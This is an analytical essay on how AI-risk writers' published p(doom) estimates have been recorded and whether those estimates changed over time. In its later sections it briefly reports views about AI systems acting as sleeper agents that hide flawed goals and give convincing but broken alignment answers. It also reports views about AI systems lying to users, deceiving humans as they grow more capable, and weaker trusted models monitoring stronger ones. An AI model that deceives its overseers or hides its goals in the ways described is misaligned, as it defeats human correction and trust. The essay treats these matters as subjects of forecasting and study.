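In the comments under his April post, Christiano also gave a figure of about 50% for a different question, the chance that human-built AI takes over if nobody makes any effort to prevent it. His estimate given the efforts he expected was 15%. If people went on making no effort indefinitely, he thought eventual takeover was 80–90% likely, though he doubted that "no effort" was a coherent assumption. A reader could easily take this 50% as confirmation that he gives AI takeover an even chance.

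### What the lists record

Wikipedia's list, PauseAI's and the 2023 table by AI Impacts differ in how much information they keep.

| | Wikipedia | PauseAI | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many of the fourteen early writers appear | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Outcome | In footnotes to some entries | One broad definition for everybody | A separate column |
| Date | The day, though 9 of 39 entries have none | None for individuals | The year |
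| Ranges | Printed as ranges | One place per person in a ranking | Printed as ranges |
| Superseded numbers | Usually replaced | Usually replaced, with an occasional note | Kept, with a column marking the latest |

AI Impacts has the best table for tracking changes of view, but it last edited the table in December 2023, when it was already out of date. The table marks Christiano's 10% from 2019 as his most recent estimate, although he had given newer ones in 2021 and April 2023. Wikipedia's table lists his current probability as 50%. Both tables reproduce something he said, but the 10% is an expected loss of value from failing to align AI, while the 50% is a chance of doom from many causes.

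Wikipedia's dates often don't show when an estimate was made. It lists Toby Ord's 10% under 8 October 2023, the date of a news article about the 1 in 6 figure in *The Precipice*, which came out in March 2020. Anyone relying on the list would think Ord gave his estimate after ChatGPT appeared. Yudkowsky's entry, "over 95%", has no date.

Ranges can also be misreported. Wikipedia gives the estimate of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, as 10–90%. But in the quotation in its footnote, Karnofsky was describing other people's estimates. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover, if transformative AI arrived very soon, below 10% or above 90%. PauseAI has to put him at a single point in its ranking, and he appears just above someone whose figure on Wikipedia is 50%. If PauseAI used the midpoint, it treated his limits on reasonable confidence as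 a personal estimate of 50%.

PauseAI warns readers that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon. Its own definition is broad enough to include a bioweapon that kills a large part of the population and a cyberattack that causes social collapse. But it then ranks everyone's estimates on one scale, alongside the risks of Russian roulette and shark attacks, which encourages readers to make the comparison it warned against.

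Less careful lists contain plainer mistakes. *P(doom) ranges from 10 to 99% depending on who you ask*, a forum post summarising what guests on AI safety podcasts had said, lists the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo at around 20%, the same as Scott Alexander, while Wikipedia lists Kokotajlo at 70–80%. The post also attributes an estimate of about 10% to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but Wikipedia attributes a 10% estimate from an interview with Pichai to the interviewer, Lex Fridman.

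Its author, bardoonii, accepted a reader's criticism that the sample was biased. Safety podcasts mostly invite people who already take alignment seriously, and sceptics who appear tend to dispute the premise instead of giving a number. The 10% in the title is the lowest figure in that collection, and many people outside it would give a lower one.

A disagreement between two lists can also look like a change of mind. In 2023 AI Impacts recorded that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put a 2% probability on the generative AI race playing a central causal role in human extinction. As of October 2026, Wikipedia lists him at 5–50%, with a footnote explaining that the figure depends on the definition of doom and covers "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" with AI as a cause. That outcome is broader than extinction, so the higher figure doesn't show that he became more worried.

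### Hedges, and whose opinion a number contains

Christiano told his interviewers in 2019 that his numbers were "very made up". In the 2023 post he asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. Those answers range from odds of 1 to 2 to 2 to 1, so his published odds could quadruple without any change in his view. He added that only one of his estimates, the 15% for takeover by AI that humans build, had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

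AI Impacts prints its warning about such hedges above the table, so anyone who copies a row leaves the warning behind.

In September 2026, when the public discovered these estimates, Axios explained that inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. People outside hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety say that the next generation of planes has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Including the researcher's hedge with the number corrects an exaggerated idea of how much the researcher knows. But someone who says "10%, but I made that up" could be too low as easily as too high, so the hedge is no reason to think the danger is smaller.

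Readers also need to know whether a number includes an adjustment for what other people think, a distinction Richard Ngo raised about Yudkowsky. For Geoffrey Hinton, Wikipedia gives both his own impression, above 50%, and his figure after taking other views into account, 10–20%. Axios reports only the 10–20% figure. PauseAI notes that he "recently" said "Kinda 50-50" about good outcomes and had earlier mentioned 10%. He may have been answering in two different ways, but a reader could think he had become much more worried.

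Suppose a researcher estimates a 50% probability of catastrophe from their own reasoning, their colleagues' estimates average 10%, and the researcher weights the two equally. Their adjusted estimate is 30%. If the colleagues' average later rises to 20%, the adjusted estimate rises to 35%, even though the researcher has no new argument of their own.

Adjusted numbers are usually labelled "all things considered", which can mislead because the phrase has been used for two different adjustments. Christiano used it in 2023 for estimates that allowed for people's efforts to prevent a disaster. In Hinton's entry, it refers to taking other people's opinions into account. Shah's 10% from 2019 was not adjusted for either.

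### Should anyone ask for p(doom)?

Wikipedia traces the term "p(doom)" to a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left on LessWrong in May 2009. The term spread as shorthand among people who discussed AI risk online, and reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Some LessWrong readers assumed that Yudkowsky had invented it, and one was surprised to find him complaining about it.

Yudkowsky's complaint extends his 2008 objection to invented numbers. He wrote that forcing intuitions into numbers may "do violence to your own mind". He also thought that trading percentages tells people little about how the other person expects events to unfold. He suggested asking instead for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that would prevent extinction. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has also said he generally hates being asked for his p(doom).

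Others object to how people use the answers. Someone with a low number may dismiss anyone with a high one, and vice versa. *Varieties of Doom* says that its author used to give 12% in private while feeling that "doom" ran several ideas together. He then found that people with a figure over 10% were labeled "doomers", and that the label came with assumptions about what they should do. A threshold like that gives people a reason to choose their number by the group it puts them in.

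A commenter on LessWrong compared p(doom) to an average. If two people at a party each say their average is seven, they will probably think they agree, although the numbers they averaged may have nothing in common. Before speaking, they were at least aware that they didn't know each other's numbers.

Shlegeris disagreed with Yudkowsky, calling the chance of AI takeover "a totally reasonable question". He thought it would be crazy never to give an overall estimate when discussing that risk, especially for someone with opinions as strong as Yudkowsky's. But in his own work he most often uses the chance of a bad outcome given a particular degree of misalignment and a particular set of precautions, which helps him decide which situations to prepare for. He also thought that estimates of when AI will arrive matter more to decisions than the overall probability of takeover.

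So Shlegeris was defending a question with a definite outcome, and his defence doesn't extend to p(doom), which leaves the outcome open.

Yudkowsky's alternative also has problems. Commenters asked whose policy it would be, since a United Nations treaty, an American regulation and a decision by the leading laboratories are very different. Several measures might work together even if none would be enough alone. It was also unclear how much risk a policy could leave and still count as preventing extinction. Limits of 10%, 1% and zero would call for different policies. One person compared it to asking in 1875 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France in the next fifty years.

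Another proposal was to ask for two probabilities of catastrophe, one if somebody builds superintelligence soon with present techniques and one overall. This would separate how hard the problem is from how well people will handle it. A critic replied that nobody will build superintelligence with exactly the present techniques, so the first number could greatly overstate the real risk, and people would quote it as a forecast anyway.

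The question about the chance of AI takeover by a stated date is the most useful of these for tracking changes of view, because the same person can answer it again later and a reader can compare the answers. A policy question would also show changes that a percentage leaves out, such as when a writer who once thought better safety research would be enough now wants a worldwide halt but gives the same number. But most early writers gave their baseline numbers without being asked either question, so readers have to rely on the remarks that exist.

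### How to check a quoted probability

1. Follow the citations until you reach the person's own words in a post, recording or transcript. For Christiano's 50%, that means going past Wikipedia and the Independent to the podcast.
2. Copy the question and the whole answer, including any other numbers in it. Keep ranges and hedges as the person gave them, and don't calculate a midpoint.
3. Find the day on which the person spoke or wrote. The date on a list may be when a newspaper ran the story or when an editor opened the page.
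4. Write down the outcome, the condition and the period. If the person didn't state one, leave it blank, even if the context makes a guess tempting.
5. Check whether the number is the person's own impression or includes other people's views, and whether it assumes that anyone tries to prevent the disaster.
6. Search for corrections and later statements by the same person, starting with the following few weeks and the comments under the original. Christiano's clarification came within a week.
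7. Compare the number with an older one only if the two form a matched pair.

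## Whose estimates rose, held steady or fell?

Only two of the fourteen early writers, Christiano and Shah, have published comparable estimates from two different dates. In both cases the later estimate is from 2021, so these comparisons can't show how either writer responded to ChatGPT or anything since. Six others have said or implied which way their views moved. The published numbers from the remaining six don't show whether their estimates rose, held steady or fell.

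### The rule and the table

Two estimates form a matched pair if the same person gave one by the end of 2020 and the other later, and both cover the same outcome, condition and period. If the outcome, condition or period differs, a reader may convert one estimate into the other, but only with probabilities the writer supplied. A reader can convert Ord's conditional 20% because he also said how likely such AI was to arrive. A reader who had to guess that probability would be mixing their own view with his.

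Some writers have not published two estimates to compare but have said how their view changed. Shlegeris, for example, wrote that his estimate used to be much higher. Such remarks show the direction of the change but not its size. The table marks these cases "own words".

| Writer | Baseline | Later statements | What differs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2019: 10% of the future's value lost, on average, through failure to align AI | 2021: 10–20%. 2026: 15% chance of irreversible loss of control within three years | 2021: nothing. 2026: outcome and period | Comparable as stated: steady or slightly up to 2021 |
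| Shah | 2019: 10% without further work by longtermists | 2021: 10%. 2026: AI will "probably not" take over | 2021: nothing important. 2026: no number | Comparable as stated: steady to 2021 |
| Ord | 2020: 10%, existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | 2024: no large change | No new number | Own words: steady to 2024 |
| Hanson | 2019: thinks others overestimate the danger | 2024: under 1% | No baseline number | Own words: steady |
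| Yudkowsky | 2011: above 10%. Remembered: about 50% | 2022: survival very unlikely | No exact later number, no period | Own words: rose |
| Critch | None. Remembered: 10–15% for AI escaping control | 2023: 15–25%. 2024: 35% | The remembered figure may date from after 2020 | Own words: rose |
| Alexander | None | 2023: 33%. 2025: 20% | No baseline number | Own words: fell |
| Shlegeris | 2020: 50%, existential catastrophe | 2023: 25%, AI coup. 2026: 35%, takeover within ten years | Outcome and period | Own words: fell by 2023 |
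| Armstrong | 2020: 5–30% | None known | No later number | Not comparable |
| Gleave | 2019: 30–40% | None known | No later number | Not comparable |
| Legg | 2011: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | None known | No later number | Not comparable |
| Bostrom | 2002: at least 25%, all risks | None known | No later number | Not comparable |
| Soares | None | 2021: 77% by 2070 | No baseline number | Not comparable |
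| Grace | None | 2022: 7%. 2023: 19% | No baseline number | Not comparable |

No writer's estimates can be made comparable by conversion, because each conversion needs a figure the writer never gave. Christiano did not estimate how much of the future's value a loss of control would destroy, and Shlegeris did not estimate what share of existential catastrophes would be coups. Ord has not said whether he still gives humanity an 80% chance of staying in charge of AI now that he expects it much sooner.

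Of the eight writers who could be classified, four held steady, two became more worried and two became less worried. That is too few people to show a trend. Since 2023, more estimates seem to have risen than fallen. Critch's estimate for AI escaping control rose in 2024, Shlegeris's for takeover had risen by 2026, and Christiano's has probably risen too, while Alexander's fell.

### Robin Hanson's low estimate

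Hanson never gave a number in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, although his interviewers asked for his credence that AI would pose a significant risk of harm if effective altruists made no extra effort on safety. He answered that he worried about false alarms. He said enthusiasts had been announcing for fifty years that it was time to colonise space, and people had learned to ignore them. He feared that the public would learn to ignore warnings about AI in the same way and then react too late to a real danger.

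The month before, one of the interviewers, Robert Long, had got a figure from another sceptic, the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Long (2019) quotes Davis as giving less than a 1% chance that autonomous AI will be "one of our major problems" within two hundred years. A major problem is much milder than a catastrophe, so Davis's probability of catastrophe over that period must also be below 1%.

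Hanson explained to AI Impacts why he thought people overestimated the danger. His main reason concerned "lumpiness", his term for how much progress comes in a few big jumps. If AI will arrive in a single jump, on an unknown date that averages two centuries away, it has about a half-percent chance of arriving next year, and people should prepare now because they will get no warning. If it comes from thousands of small improvements, people will see problems and can fix them while the systems are still weak.

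Hanson expected intelligence to be a large collection of specialised tools, with no central secret that could put one team far ahead of everyone else. He thought this view fitted the record of past innovation better than the view that such a secret exists. A few scientific papers attract far more citations than the rest, but they account for a fairly small share of all citations, and the pattern is about the same in every field. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives also improved fairly smoothly over time.

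Another of his reasons affects what he would count as a catastrophe. He wasn't convinced that AI would stray further from present values than our human descendants will. He pointed out that every generation has lost control of the next, and that people's values have already changed enormously. Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears*, added that people who can't accept such uncertainty might have to stop changing altogether or set up central powers to control change worldwide. Someone who thinks this way could agree with Ord about what will happen and still give existential catastrophe a lower probability, because they would see a future run by strange successors as a continuation of past change.

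Robin Hanson later gave less than a 1% chance to anything like Yudkowsky's scenario in *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, a podcast conversation with the writer Richard Hanania. In July 2024 he debated Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira put Hanson's p(doom) at under 1% and his own at around 50%.

The first of these figures covers one kind of disaster, while the second seems to cover all of them. This difference affects how they compare with two other estimates that forum commenters have attributed to Hanson. One is about 1% for a small group's AI suddenly taking over the world. The other is between 1% and 50% for AI catastrophes in general, where "AI" includes software copies of human brains. Both are secondhand, so neither can serve as a baseline. If both are accurate, the 1% fits his later answer to Hanania,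 but comparing the 50% upper bound with Shapira's figure would suggest a large drop in his estimate that may never have happened.

Hanson's reasons in 2024 were close to those he gave in 2019. In Shapira's *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Hanson said the measure he cares about most is the share of jobs that machines do more cheaply than people. He thought it "not at all crazy" that people might still do some jobs better in 2100. He also argued that economies grow mainly because innovations spread, and that small parts of the world rarely grow much faster than the whole for long. Shapira replied that an idea can spread inside a single AI in under a millisecond, so Hanson's own theory should imply an explosion. That reply is incomplete because the idea would still have to reach factories and laboratories outside the AI.

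After chatbots became popular, Hanson restated his position. He thought the next great economic transition would last about a decade, long enough for ordinary software testing to reveal problems. He also thought chatbots were an odd reason for alarm because they were so unlike the self-improving agents with hidden intentions that people feared. This second argument has weakened as companies have trained language models to act as agents.

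His timeline has held up less well than his case for gradual change. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. If he was wrong about that, early safety work was more useful than he allowed, but AI could still be arriving in small steps. He told AI Impacts he would change his mind if a new design made a system ten or a hundred times better than its rivals, or if the trend of job automation broke. He had studied automation ratings for about 800 kinds of American job and found that the features that predicted a job's automation had hardly changed in twenty years.

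### Scott Alexander's 33% and 20%

Alexander had written about AI risk for years before 2021, but he doesn't seem to have published a probability in that time, and Aird's database had no entry for him. In March 2023 he put the chance that "we die" at "probably around 33%" in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He admitted going back and forth more than he could justify. He set no deadline, but pictured AI as clever as a human genius in the 2030s and AI able to kill everyone in the 2040s.

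Alexander was hopeful because he expected many generations of weaker AI to come before any AI capable of killing everyone. An AI that wanted to do that, he argued, would need far more than human genius, because it would have to invent its weapons in secret and under hostile conditions. Some of the earlier systems would be as clever as Einstein and at least partly cooperative. They could work on alignment and defences in the open, with all the computing power and data people could give them, and he expected them to be good enough in time.

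He also said this could fail if some of the helpful systems were sleeper agents, clever enough to hide a fault in their goals. If asked to solve alignment, they would give a convincing answer that didn't work, and the next generation of systems would have the same fault.

He thought the answers to six questions would determine which story came true. He leaned towards optimism on several, expecting AI to acquire consistent long-term goals gradually and progress in general to come without sudden jumps. He also thought people could check some alignment methods that they couldn't have invented. For instance, they could check a method for reading an AI's thoughts by trying it on many test systems. He was least hopeful that people would respond well to catching a few sleeper agents, since they might decide, for example, that one cake-making robot had gone wrong and all the others were fine.

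In April 2025 Alexander went on the Dwarkesh Podcast with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo to discuss *AI 2027*, a scenario they had written with several colleagues. Kokotajlo put his p(doom) at 70%. Alexander said his was the lowest on the team, "more like 20%". He was counting only human extinction, and said the other 80% included a lot of really bad outcomes, such as rule by an oligarchy. He separately gave about a 20% chance that events would move as fast as in the scenario.

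The 33% and 20% estimates are comparable because both are about whether humanity survives AI and neither has a deadline. His odds of doom fell from 1:2 to 1:4, which means he treated what he learned in those two years as twice as likely if catastrophe wasn't coming as if it was. His estimate goes back and forth, so part of the drop could be ordinary fluctuation.

He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that language models were one reason he was "more hopeful than I used to be". He thought they were much better than what people working on alignment had expected, which was agents that learned by playing against themselves. This comparison suggests he meant more hopeful than before language models became dominant, so the table lists him as less worried than in the baseline period.

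Another of Alexander's reasons was that he wasn't fully convinced AI would be misaligned by default, even though companies were rewarding it for success, which encourages power-seeking, while also telling it not to seek power in particular ways. He also expected AI to work hard on the alignment problem whatever its goals, because even a misaligned system would want its successors to share its goals. But he said he had no idea whether that work would produce a solution before people lost control.

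In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), he defined AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also discusses the gap between AGI and an AI that could produce a century's worth of new technology in a year. He says the gap could be wider partly because training data makes it easier to improve up to the human level than beyond it. A wide gap would help his 2023 argument, because people would have longer to use the cooperative systems before the dangerous ones appeared.

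### Why language models reassured some people

Others have given the same reason as Alexander, and Ord made a similar point in 2024. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), language models learn to understand human values from the writing they are trained on, whereas nobody knew how to teach those values to a self-taught game player such as AlphaGo Zero. Shah was less impressed because he had always worried about much more capable systems.

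The largest reported fall is that of David Dalrymple, who directs a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and isn't among the fourteen. According to Transformer, in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even supposing that alignment research made no more progress. Justifying a fall that large would take evidence between 8 and 19 times as likely if extinction isn't coming as if it is. He said current models were more aligned than he had expected, and he was optimistic about using weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones.

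By July his figure was 5%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026). He had also stopped believing that countries would coordinate on using AI safely. He now placed his hope in the AI systems themselves, which might recognise shared ideas of what is good and band together to defend them. Many people who remain worried would see a failure to coordinate as a reason to raise their estimates.

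Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He told Transformer that alignment is easier than people expected because developers "can fail at it many times" and learn from their mistakes. He thinks no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone, since models are expensive to build, improve slowly during training and have so far progressed very smoothly. Hanson has said essentially the same thing since 2008.

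A writer can lower their estimate and still be dissatisfied with how things are going. In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment* (2026), a forum writer says their own estimate fell over about five years, mainly because of the properties of language models. They guess that making AI safe will take less work than the Apollo programme but more than making steam engines safe. They think only 10–20% of the work is done and don't expect anyone to finish it before superintelligence arrives.

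### Why others became more worried

Kokotajlo welcomed language models for the same reason as Alexander. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that in 2015 he had imagined companies training an AI to win every video game and only then teaching it English. Such an AI would learn to pursue winning before it understood people, and it might then learn to say whatever earned it a reward and betray its makers later. He was glad that understanding had come first. His p(doom) was still 70%, partly because he thought many things had to go right. The United States would have to slow down enough to solve alignment, but not so much that China took the lead, and the few people in charge would then have to agree to share power.

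That last step may explain some of the difference between Kokotajlo's 70% and Alexander's 20%. Kokotajlo mentioned dictatorship when explaining his number, while Alexander deliberately excluded oligarchy from his.

Kokotajlo had also lost faith in the AI companies. He used to favour secrecy because he hoped a responsible company would get ahead of its rivals and spend its lead on safety. By 2025 he expected the leading company to carry on developing AI instead. He said many employees thought the models already seemed fine, and many of the rest planned to deal with problems as they came up. He expected perhaps ten experts inside one company to be responsible for aligning the most advanced AI, when he wanted a hundred or even five hundred across many organisations. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he warned that if a handful of companies each ran a million copies of their best few models,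 about ten minds would decide almost everything.

The early writers who became more worried also mostly cite people's behavior. Critch raised his estimate after watching how Microsoft released its models, and Yudkowsky complained that humanity was hardly trying. Christiano's 2026 warning was partly about time, since he thought full automation of AI research might be only several years away.

Alexander also gave technical reasons, telling the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies were moving back towards the trial-and-error training that had first frightened people, and would "face all of these problems again". He thought people would explain away every warning. Ten years earlier, he said, they would have called an AI lying to its users a clear sign of danger, but AI systems now lie all the time and everyone, including him, treats it as a side effect of training.

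Some researchers doubt that success with today's models will carry over to stronger ones. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because no model is really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that methods for supervising AI had worked better than he expected, but that much of this would start to fail once models were far more capable than people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects trouble when AI becomes more powerful than humans, because it will have many more ways to deceive them. He has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

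Some writers still base their estimates on the original theory. When a reader asked the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström where his double-digit estimates came from, he replied that the problem was too complicated for an exact calculation, but that the situation as a whole pointed to extinction as the default outcome if people built superintelligence soon. He based this partly on the argument that a highly intelligent AI can have almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives it a reason to gain power. Language models don't refute that argument, but they do weaken the assumption that an AI's goals will have little to do with human ones.

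Writers who became less worried mostly cite how AI systems turned out, while those who became more worried mostly cite companies, governments and the time left. Both groups could be right, and a writer who accepts both sets of reasons might halve their estimate of the chance that alignment fails for technical reasons, double their estimate of the chance that companies rush, and publish the same overall probability as before.

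### Do the verdicts survive stricter rules?

The eight verdicts depend on which estimates are included. The next table shows each verdict under three changes: ending the baseline period a year earlier, dropping numbers a writer gave from memory, and dropping estimates with no stated period.

| Verdict | Baseline ends in 2019 | No remembered numbers | Stated periods only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: steady | Survives | Survives | Fails |
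| Shah: steady | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| Ord: steady | Survives | Survives | **Survives** |
| Hanson: steady | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| Yudkowsky: rose | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| Critch: rose | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| Alexander: fell | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| Shlegeris: fell | Fails | Survives | Fails |

Moving the cutoff to the end of 2019 makes little difference. Shlegeris would no longer have a baseline, because he gave his 50% estimate in 2020. The figures in Ord's book would no longer count as early, but his 2018 remarks would. In those remarks, he put the total risk from all causes at 1 in 6, or about 17%, and the risk from biotechnology at a quarter to a half of the risk from AI, which left at most about 14% for AI. Armstrong's 5–30% estimate, from 2020, would count as a later one. It is lower than the 33–50% he gave in 2014, but the 50% was for an AI that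 was already superintelligent, so the two estimates still aren't comparable.

Excluding remembered numbers weakens the evidence more. Yudkowsky's only remaining earlier figure is "larger than 10%", which is compatible with his having been nearly certain of doom all along. Critch has no earlier figure left. This also excludes Shah, because he said in 2021 that he was repeating stored answers and would probably get something different if he worked them out again.

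Alexander and Shlegeris pass this test only because they recalled how they had felt, not a specific probability. If their recollections are also excluded, no one counts as having changed their view since the baseline period, and only Christiano, Ord and Hanson still have a verdict. Every verdict of change therefore depends on the writer's own memory. The best evidence of change that doesn't depend on memory is the fall in Alexander's estimate from 33% to 20%, but both figures date from after 2020.

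Neither Christiano nor Shah set a deadline, so requiring a stated period excludes both matched pairs. This test is probably too strict. A missing deadline makes it hard to compare two people's estimates, but it matters less when one person leaves it out both times, as Christiano did. Only Ord passes all three tests, though he did not publish a second number.

### How a false trend could appear

Writers who have changed their estimates have more reason to publish a later one than writers who haven't. In a group of a hundred writers, ten might become more worried, ten less worried, and eighty might not change. If half of those who changed published a later estimate, but only one in ten of the others did, there would be ten reports of a change and eight of no change. A reader would conclude that most writers had changed their estimates when only a fifth had. Armstrong, Gleave, Legg and Bostrom,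 who have no known later estimate, may not have changed theirs.

Estimates can also seem to be rising or falling overall when they aren't, if one kind of change attracts more attention. A safety researcher who stops worrying makes a better story than one who worries slightly more, and Transformer called the recent cases "remarkable". If ten writers became less worried and ten became more worried, but eight of the first group said so and only four of the second, the public would hear of twice as many falls as rises.

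The opposite bias may have affected the early numbers. Bensinger suspected in 2021 that optimists had been more willing to publish, because a low figure made them sound sober. If pessimists have since become more willing to publish, the average published estimate would rise even if nobody's view had changed. Following the same people over time avoids this problem only for writers who published in both periods, and most of the fourteen didn't.

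Interviewers' preferences can affect which estimates get published. When Kokotajlo described his p(doom) as "infamously high", his host on the Dwarkesh Podcast wondered whether he should have asked about it at the start. Shapira, who hosts a show of debates about doom, has said that more than a third of his guests reject estimates between 10% and 90%. Choosing guests with extreme estimates makes writers seem further apart than they are, and it can also suggest a trend where there is none. If someone's estimate wanders between 20% and 40% and an editor publishes it when it is near 40%, the next published estimate will probably be lower.

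Writers also read each other's numbers. Alexander began his 2023 post with a list of other people's estimates, from Scott Aaronson's 2% to more than 90% for Yudkowsky. His own 33% was between the 30% he listed for the average person working on alignment and the 35% he listed for the forecaster Eli Lifland. If a few prominent people move and others adjust towards them, eight verdicts may reflect only two or three independent judgments. Alexander's later drop to 20% is harder to explain this way, because he was then part of a team whose other members all gave higher numbers.
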